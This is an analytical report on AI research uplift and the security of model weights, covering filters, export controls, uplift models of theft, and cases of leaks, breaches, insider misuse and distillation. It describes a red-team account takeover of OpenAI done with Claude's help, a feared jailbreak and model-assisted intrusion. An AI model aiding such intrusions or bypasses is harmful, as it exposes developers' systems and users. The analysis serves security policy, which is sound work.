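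Anthropic's filter for AI research is far narrower than its filter for biology. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the classifiers catch a large fraction of the biology requests Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm), and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. If Anthropic had filtered AI research as broadly, it would have lost many customers who are programmers or researchers.

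A narrow filter can at least be fairly accurate. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for software developers, reports few false alarms in this category as of September 2026. The company is confident enough to charge for blocked requests, although it concedes that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter. This weakens the claim that frontier development can't be distinguished from ordinary research, because few students design AI chips. But a rival can still get help with most of its researchers' daily work, such as cleaning data, debugging code and analysing results.

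Even on the blocked tasks, the rival loses only part of the uplift. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked Fable request normally goes to a weaker model, which Anthropic says is Opus 5 for this category. Opus 5 has no filter for AI development, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The newer Opus 5.5 has one, but its blocked requests also go to Opus 5. The filter therefore means only that a rival uses a somewhat older model instead of Anthropic's best one for a small share of its work.

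Anthropic first planned to hide the filter, making Fable 5 less useful for these tasks without telling the user, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal signals. A hidden limit is harder to get around, because a rival can't easily tell which requests trigger it, but it also leaves honest researchers unsure whether a bad answer reflects the model's real ability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics feared it would undermine academic tests of the model. Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible within two days of the launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

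Interconnects saw the policy as a way to entrench Anthropic's lead. The filter's design gives some support to that view. Anthropic's safety reason applies to developers with poor safeguards, but the filter blocks requests by subject, so it affects careful developers too. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give vetted biologists and security specialists fuller access, but its help pages mention none for AI developers. Its documentation also explains the category by pointing to the commercial terms on competing models. This doesn't prove that the safety concern is insincere, but a company that wanted only to protect its market could have built much the same filter.

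Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite restriction, in which the laboratory with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else kept access (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Howard reasoned that the frontier would then not advance. His proposal points to a weakness in restricting only customers, which slows the followers while the leader still uses its model to speed up its own research. But the frontier would stay still only until a follower caught up, and the plan would then depend on that laboratory stopping too. It also wouldn't address Anthropic's worry, since less careful developers would keep all the help they could buy.

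### Models kept inside the company

A developer can also refuse to sell a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, largely autonomous tasks, and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them, so it was not withholding the model specifically to deny rivals research help.

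When a developer keeps a model internal, it gets all of the direct uplift and rivals get none, so the capability gap is likely to widen. Outsiders also can't use the model without the developer's consent unless they steal it. The argument for security is strongest in this case, because hosted access gives rivals only older models.

A limited release falls in between. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations that defend important software. Vetting like this can keep a competitor out, but the advantage may not last long. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. It argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and that governments should use that time to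 strengthen defences. Better defences against cyberattacks are a good response to a model that finds software flaws, but they do less to stop a rival from using the same model to build a stronger one.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

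The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Lawfare reported that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but President Trump rescinded that rule. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog said it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. If it doesn't, export law could still cover a file of weights sent abroad but would be a poor tool for controlling hosted access.

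Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help with cyberattacks. Research uplift was not the stated concern. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

The government eased the order on 26 June. According to Tech Policy Press, the change let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, only to a short list of government-approved partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with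 them. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July.

For 19 days, rivals everywhere lost any research help Fable 5 gave them beyond what the next best model could provide. Suppose a laboratory worked at 1.5 times its unaided speed with Fable 5 and 1.3 times with the next best model. It would have lost the equivalent of 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 days of unaided progress. Anthropic also lost some research help, because its foreign researchers could not use its best models for two weeks of that period.

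Nationality is also a crude test for research uplift. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, including those at competing laboratories, while shutting out foreign students and, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted, cyber defenders in partner countries. A longer order of this kind would hurt foreign rivals more and give them a stronger reason to steal the weights, and no licence requirement can prevent that theft.

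## How a stolen model speeds up its new owner's research

A rival that steals a leading model gains in two ways. The catch-up gain is that the rival immediately has a better AI system than it could yet build, which it can use for anything the model does well, from writing software to finding security flaws. The speed-up gain is that the rival can also use the model for AI research and so develop its own later models sooner.

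A thief gets the catch-up gain from any strong model, even one that is useless for research. Only the speed-up gain gives a company a reason to tighten security specifically because a model has become better at AI research. The size of the speed-up gain depends mostly on how much of the company's research ability the thief gets by taking the weights, and on what the thief could have used instead.

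### What the weights leave behind

A thief gets everything the model learned in training, including its skill at programming and its ability to work through a long task. But the weights don't contain instructions for making another model like it, or show which of the developer's many design choices made it good. That knowledge is spread across the developer's code, training data, records of experiments (including the many that failed) and the memories of its staff.

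Anthropic behaves as if knowledge about its research is worth a lot to competitors. It let the testing organisation METR study how much AI was speeding up that research, then cut from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial reasons to cut too much, so this doesn't prove that the missing facts would help a rival greatly. Still, Anthropic keeps its research data private even though it sells access to its models to almost anyone.

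A thief can partly make up for not having the original training data and methods. It can keep training the stolen model, or have the model write training data for a new one, which passes on part of the benefit of the original data. Both approaches work best while the thief stays close to the stolen design. Once it trains a larger model from scratch, it depends on its own methods again, and the new model may be worse than the stolen one if those methods are poor.

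The thief also needs people with good judgement. For its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. They praised its "raw power" but found that it lacked taste, couldn't manage a vague week-long task by itself, and had too little context about the organisation to set priorities. Models have improved a lot since then, so a thief today would need to supply less judgement, though probably still some.

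Finally, a thief who steals weights still needs chips to run the model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A rival laboratory is much better equipped than an ordinary user, but if it has a tenth of the victim's chips, it can run only roughly a tenth as many copies.

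### Whether the benefit comes from the model or the workflow

Anthropic's figures give some support to Google's caveat that a thief with only the weights misses the benefit of the workflows built around them. In its 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. The software around the model clearly mattered, but the models were also improving, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

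A thief can replace much of that software. Free and commercial programs let a model edit files, run code and work with other agents, and a rival laboratory that uses any coding model already has such programs. It could connect the stolen model to them, and a model that is good at programming can help write whatever is missing. Researchers need longer to link a model to their laboratory's own code and experiment records, and to learn which tasks to give it. But the thief needs links to its own systems, so the victim's links would be of limited use to it.

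In Anthropic's February survey, none of the 16 respondents thought it more likely than not that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This suggests that good tools can't make up for a weak model. A thief would be in the opposite position, with a strong model and ordinary tools. A fair test of Google's caveat would compare two teams using the same model, one with its laboratory's internal tools and one with public ones. Without such a comparison, it seems reasonable to assume that lacking the internal tools would delay a well-equipped rival by some months. It would be a much bigger obstacle for a group that has never run AI agents at scale.

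### From more work to faster progress

Suppose a stolen model lets the thief's researchers do three times as much work. They still have to wait for experiments, so their research speeds up by less than that. A simple way to express this is:

speed = L^a

Here L is the labour multiplier, in this case 3, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly progress depends on labour. Tripling labour would triple the speed of progress if a were 1 and leave it unchanged if a were 0. With a = 0.5, which treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, the speed is multiplied by 3^0.5 = 1.73. It is multiplied by 1.39 with a = 0.3 and by 2.16 with a = 0.7.

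Running the stolen model also takes chips away from experiments. If the thief uses a quarter of its research chips to run the model, three quarters are left for experiments. With a = 0.5, the speed is then (3 × 0.75)^0.5 = 1.5.

These speeds apply only to progress in algorithms, and stealing a model doesn't give the thief any chips for larger training runs. If algorithms and chips each account for half of AI progress, as in the earlier comparison of Google's thresholds, an algorithm speed of 1.73 gives an overall speed of 0.5 × 1.73 + 0.5 = 1.37. Anthropic likewise warns in a footnote to its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of AI progress.

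Claims about uplift can sound very different depending on which of the two measures they use. The median respondent in Anthropic's February survey estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 100%. On the assumptions above, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.41 and overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.21. Anthropic judged at the time, with low confidence, that its models were still improving at a fairly steady rate, but a 21% increase would be easy to miss.

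### Current estimates of the speed-up

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside look at how fast a leading laboratory is progressing. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

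The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

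Not all of this acceleration comes from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

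The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Taking 80% of the increase in the index gives almost the same number: 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On the assumptions used above, that productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only about 15%.

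In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to estimate the labour multiplier behind it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. To double the overall pace of progress, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because chips contribute too. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour multiplier must be the square of that, or roughly four to nine. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the faster pace now takes about ten times the labour.

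Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times, which fits, but such surveys are weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

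The figure of 1.7 is probably near the top of the plausible range for a thief. It describes a company that uses its best unreleased models with its own tools and many chips. A thief with the same weights and fewer chips would gain less. The figure also comes from tasks with clear answers, and researchers may be gaining less on work that is harder to score.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

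The formula speed = L^a sets no upper limit on speed. Under it, if a stolen model could do the work of a million researchers, progress would keep getting faster as the thief ran more copies. Many researchers doubt this, because testing each idea takes chips, and the number of chips is fixed in the short run. If they are right, there is a limit to how much even a model that automates research could speed up a thief's progress.

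Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made this argument in 2025. It used a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. With labour (L) and computing power for experiments (E) given equal weight, the formula is:

speed = (0.5 × E^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the simple one with a = 0.5. When ρ is negative, no amount of labour can push progress past a certain speed. The table shows the speed of algorithmic progress for different labour multipliers, with computing power held fixed.

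| Labour multiplier | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No maximum | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Epoch had no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before AI became ten times as efficient.

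Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, replies to this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and objects to using factory data for several reasons. Economists typically measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but Epoch extrapolates the result over several orders of magnitude. The economists' data also show what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas better AI models would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times.

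The objection that matters most for theft is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and the compute these need doesn't fall as the largest runs grow. Forethought replies that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That seems a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments already limit progress, though a limit could still appear once labour becomes abundant.

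Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that AI research could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily labour can replace computing power in AI companies. Using their baseline model, they estimated that it can do so quite easily. Using a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they estimated that it can hardly do so at all. If the second estimate is right, extra labour adds almost nothing without more chips, and a stolen model would barely speed up the thief's research. Their data on computing power and wages were thin, and the result depends heavily on whether researchers need large experiments.

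The 2026 evidence counts against the most pessimistic view. If algorithms and chips each account for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as before. That is above the maximum of 2 in the last column but compatible with Epoch's −0.4, which would require about nine times the labour, close to Cotra's estimate. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic cut that analysis from the published version. The comparison also assumes that labour and computing power were equally scarce at the start. If laboratories had plenty of chips and too few good researchers, extra labour could speed up their progress by more than the table's figures before chips became the limit.

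Later theoretical work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing power for experiments out of its model but notes that it could be a real constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI research could run short of human labour, good data or computing power to run the models.

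The dispute matters little for a model that modestly speeds up human researchers, since the results for tripled labour differ by only about 15% across the table. It matters much more for a model that can automate research, because a hundredfold increase in labour could make algorithmic progress either twice or ten times as fast. Google's recommendation of SL4 for that kind of model therefore rests partly on an unanswered research question.

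### How much lead a theft costs

A simple formula combines the two gains. Suppose a thief trails the leading developer by g baseline months, meaning months of AI progress at the pace it would have without AI help. Holding the weights closes a share k of that gap. The thief then makes m baseline months of progress each month with the stolen model, compared with m0 without it. After T months, the leader has lost:

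lead lost = k·g + (m − m0)·T

The first term is the catch-up gain and the second is the speed-up gain. The leader's speed doesn't appear because the theft doesn't change it.

Suppose a thief is nine months behind (g = 9), its stolen copy closes the whole gap (k = 1), and it would otherwise have no AI help (m0 = 1). If the model makes the thief's research 25% faster, the leader has lost 9 + 0.25 × 12 = 12 baseline months after a year (T = 12). Nine of those months come from the catch-up gain, and the leader would have lost them even if the model were useless for research. If the model triples the speed of research, the loss is 9 + 2 × 12 = 33 months, of which 24 come from the speed-up gain.

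The leader can lose 33 months even though it was only nine months ahead. If it also works at three times the baseline speed, its lead over an unaided rival would have grown to 33 baseline months by the end of the year, and the theft eliminates all of that lead.

| Case | m | m0 | Catch-up gain | Speed-up gain | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest uplift | 1.25 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Modest uplift, but the thief already has similar help | 1.25 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
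| AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic | 1.7 | 1 | 9 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| Same estimate, but the thief already has good help | 1.7 | 1.4 | 9 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| The two gains are equal | 1.75 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Tripled research speed | 3 | 1 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

The AI Futures Project's estimate is just below the point where the two gains are equal. If a rival had no other AI help, research uplift would now nearly double the harm of a theft. But a rival can already buy or download AI help. If that help makes its research 1.4 times as fast, the further speedup from the stolen model adds only 3.6 months to the nine it would gain anyway.

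The main weakness of using modest uplift as a trigger for security is that uplift accounts for little of the loss from a theft. When a model makes research 25% faster and the thief could get a 20% speed-up elsewhere, uplift accounts for about a sixteenth of the loss. The weights may still deserve strong protection at that stage, but almost entirely for the ordinary reason that the thief gets a better model than it had. The speed-up becomes the main reason only if the stolen model is far better at research than anything else the thief can use.

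If labour and experiments matter equally, and algorithms and chips each account for half of AI progress, then progressing 1.25 times as fast takes 2.25 times the research labour, 1.75 times as fast takes 6.25 times, and three times as fast takes 25 times. Few models that merely assist researchers would provide the equivalent of 25 times the labour, so tripled speed is closer to research automation than to research uplift.

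The result also depends on how far behind the thief is, which varies a lot between rivals. For a thief only three months behind, a 25% speed-up over a year adds as much progress as catching up does. But such a thief probably already has a nearly equal model, so m0 would be close to m and the gain from the speed-up would shrink too. A thief much further behind gains more from both catching up and the speed-up, provided it has the chips and staff to use the model.

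Setting k = 1 assumes that the thief closes the whole gap. That fits someone who only wants to use the model, but a thief who has to build the next one without the victim's training methods may close much less of it. If k is 0.5, the catch-up gain falls to 4.5 months, and the speed-up gain is larger once m exceeds 1.375. A thief who also stole the methods would keep more of the catch-up gain. Delays in setting up a workflow would reduce the speed-up gain instead, and three months of preparation would cut a year's gain by a quarter.

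### How the value of a stolen copy changes with time

The formula treats m0 as constant, but it rises as the thief's own models and the ones it can buy or download improve. Suppose m0 rises steadily from 1 to m over nine months, at which point the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing anything. The speed-up gain is then nine months multiplied by half the initial difference in speed. A model that triples research speed gives 9 baseline months instead of 24, and one that adds 25% gives 1.1 months instead of 3.

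The cost of training an equivalent model falls as well. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, equivalent to halving it about every nine months. Developers may not find savings as quickly for the most advanced models, but the cost still falls, which gives a thief less reason to pay for an elaborate operation to steal a model that is already several months old.

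Research uplift also makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. If the leader works at twice the baseline speed, it can move nine months of baseline progress beyond the stolen model in four and a half months. A thief with lasting access to the victim's network could take the next model too, so the faster aging of stolen copies mainly limits the harm from a single theft.

The speed-up can also grow over time if the thief uses the stolen model to build a better one, which speeds up the thief's research further. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which was too low to sustain the loop, but the figure has been rising.

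As a rough estimate, at the same 9% per point, stealing a model ten points ahead of the thief's own would immediately make the thief's researchers about 2.4 times as productive (1.09^10). Under the same equal-weights assumptions, that would raise overall research speed by about 27%, close to the modest case in the table.

Full automation of AI research could have a much larger effect. In a 2025 Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one is the m = 3 case, and ten years in one would raise the lead lost to 9 + 9 × 12 = 117 baseline months. These estimates assume a developer with ample chips, and a thief might have too few to progress that fast. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect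 AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, so leading models could move from the modest case to full automation within about a year.

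## How models and their abilities leave a laboratory

The estimates so far assume that someone steals a leading developer's weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no case as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. However, code and design documents have left AI companies, people have used restricted models without authorisation and, if US agencies are right, rivals have used billions of tokens of these companies' model output as training data.

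The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that current security may not stop a sophisticated attacker. A state that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never notice it or might not disclose it. OpenAI told its staff about a break-in in 2023, but the public learned of it only when the press reported it more than a year later.

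The routes out of a laboratory differ in what they give the taker and in whether better protection for weights would close them.

| Route | What the taker gets | Research help it passes on | Would weight security stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by outsiders or insiders | The whole model, possibly an unreleased one, without the developer's filters | All the model can give, within the thief's supply of chips | Yes, if it is strong enough for the attacker |
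| Leak of weights by a partner | The whole model, but one the developer was willing to share | The same, though often from an older model | Only if partners meet the same standard |
| Stolen or misused accounts | Use of the model until someone notices | Full but temporary | No |
| Distillation | Some abilities of a model that is on sale | Partial, and later than the original | No |
| Loss of code, documents or know-how | Methods for building and running models | No model to use, but lasting help with later ones | Partly, through staff vetting and monitoring |

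### Weights that did get out

Model weights have leaked to the public at least twice. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that it was an old model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

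The two leaks do not contradict a record of no confirmed thefts, because Meta and Mistral had already given the files to outsiders and nobody had to break into either company. The leaks could count as theft if the term covers all unauthorised copying, but they are weak evidence of how well a laboratory can guard a file it has not shared.

The leaks also gave others almost no research uplift, because neither model could do much AI research. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 within weeks of the Llama leak, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2. The leak therefore gave most people a model of this kind four to five months early. A partner who leaked one of today's best models would give away far more research uplift.

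Developers still depend on partners, including cloud providers and specialised hosts that run models for other companies, and some of these partners have had recent break-ins. Fireworks, a host with more than 10,000 customers, lost billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data" in two breaches in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). It is unclear from that description whether the attackers took any customer's weights. Fortune reported that Mercor, a start-up that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach in April.

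Companies also expose models and code by accident. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic exposed more than 500,000 lines of code for about three hours, and that OpenAI briefly let some customers select unreleased models from a menu. The OpenAI customers could use the models but did not get the weights. Exposed code can be more useful to a rival because it may show how a developer connects its models to tools, which is part of the workflow that a thief with only the weights would lack.

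### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carried the New York Times report. Such details might improve a rival's next model, whereas stolen weights would give its researchers a better assistant right away.

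*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how a team from the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and used them to gain access to the company's internal code repositories. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main code repository. They needed less than 72 hours from their first discovery, with help from Anthropic's Claude models.

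The team reported the problem at once, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later and paid a $6,500 reward. ABC Color's *Investigadores afirman haber hackeado OpenAI con la IA Claude de Anthropic* (2026) calls the exercise authorised, but OpenAI said its reward programme explicitly excluded testing of the help forum where the break-in began. In November OpenAI engaged the firm to test how securely its systems connect to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

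A hostile group with the same access could have read OpenAI's code, and possibly the emails and messages of the affected employees. It would have learned about training methods and internal tools, which a thief needs to build on a stolen model rather than just run it. Whether it could also have reached the weights depends on how many employees have access to them. Under RAND's SL3, fewer employees do, so an attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account should still be unable to copy the model. Strong weight security would have limited the damage, but the code would still have been exposed because hundreds of engineers need it every day.

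Criminals also steal access to models without copying them. Greig reports that Google's security teams investigated several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up charges on a victim's AI accounts, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. In the earlier example, heavy use of Fable 5 cost $300 per researcher per day, so $100,000 would cover about 330 researchers for a day. The groups Google identified wanted money and resold the access. A rival laboratory could be among the buyers, but it would lose access as soon as the victim cancelled the stolen credentials.

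### Employees and contractors

The best-documented insider case in AI concerns hardware. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, took thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the pages as documents on AI chip technology, which Ding wanted for a start-up in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government.

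The judge later set aside the espionage counts. Prosecutors had pointed to documents about recreating Google's computing platform for China's needs, but the judge found no proof that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and in September Ding was sentenced to a year minus a day in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

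This case, which people often cite as evidence that China steals AI models, shows that one Google employee could remove a great deal of confidential material. He took no weights, and the court did not find that he was working for a state. The documents could help their holder build data centres and so run more copies of any model, stolen or not, but they would not provide research uplift by themselves.

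Contractors have obtained research help more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling firms, which supply human judgements for training, had used its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors took no weights and did not breach its core networks.

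Two weeks of access is worth little to a rival. If an entire laboratory had used Mythos Preview for that long, and it had raised the pace of research from 1.3 to 1.5 times the unaided speed, the laboratory would have gained 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of unaided progress. A handful of contractors would have gained much less. But access of this kind is hard to police. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who could use Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms. None of them needed the weights, so restricting access to the weights would not have stopped the misuse.

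Employees can also pass on research secrets by changing jobs. This is legal as long as they leave confidential material behind, and California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid staff from joining a competitor. Even if a laboratory searches departing engineers' laptops for documents, they will still remember which experiments failed.

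A good secret technique can be worth as much as several months of access to a better model. A technique that halves the cost of training is worth about nine months of algorithmic progress at the rate given earlier, or 4.5 baseline months if algorithms and chips matter equally. Most individual techniques save much less than half, and rivals often discover them independently.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

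Officials have described distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, in more detail than any other route. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew.

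| Company | Period | Alleged sources | Abilities or data allegedly taken | Models it was improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Reasoning, use of tools, writing, legal work | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2 and K3 |
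| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding, use of tools | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus models | Billions of tokens of data | Its own models |

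The companies allegedly got around regional bans and terms of use with the help of resellers, and cut costs by sharing subscriptions among teams of developers. Even at Fable 5's full launch price, ten billion output tokens of such data would cost $500,000, a twentieth of what RAND allows for a standard state operation.

The agencies say distillation gives these companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, but they do not say how much time it saves. They call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

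The charge against Moonshot gives some idea of how quickly a model's abilities can spread. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already gaining users in the United States. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. If they are right, some of the abilities of Anthropic's best public model reached a competitor's product within three months, even though the US government's order took Fable 5 offline for 19 days of that time.

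MiniMax is the clearest case of research uplift. Besides collecting training data, it allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and improve its own software. A company that does this gets immediate help with its research, even if it never transfers Claude's abilities to its own model.

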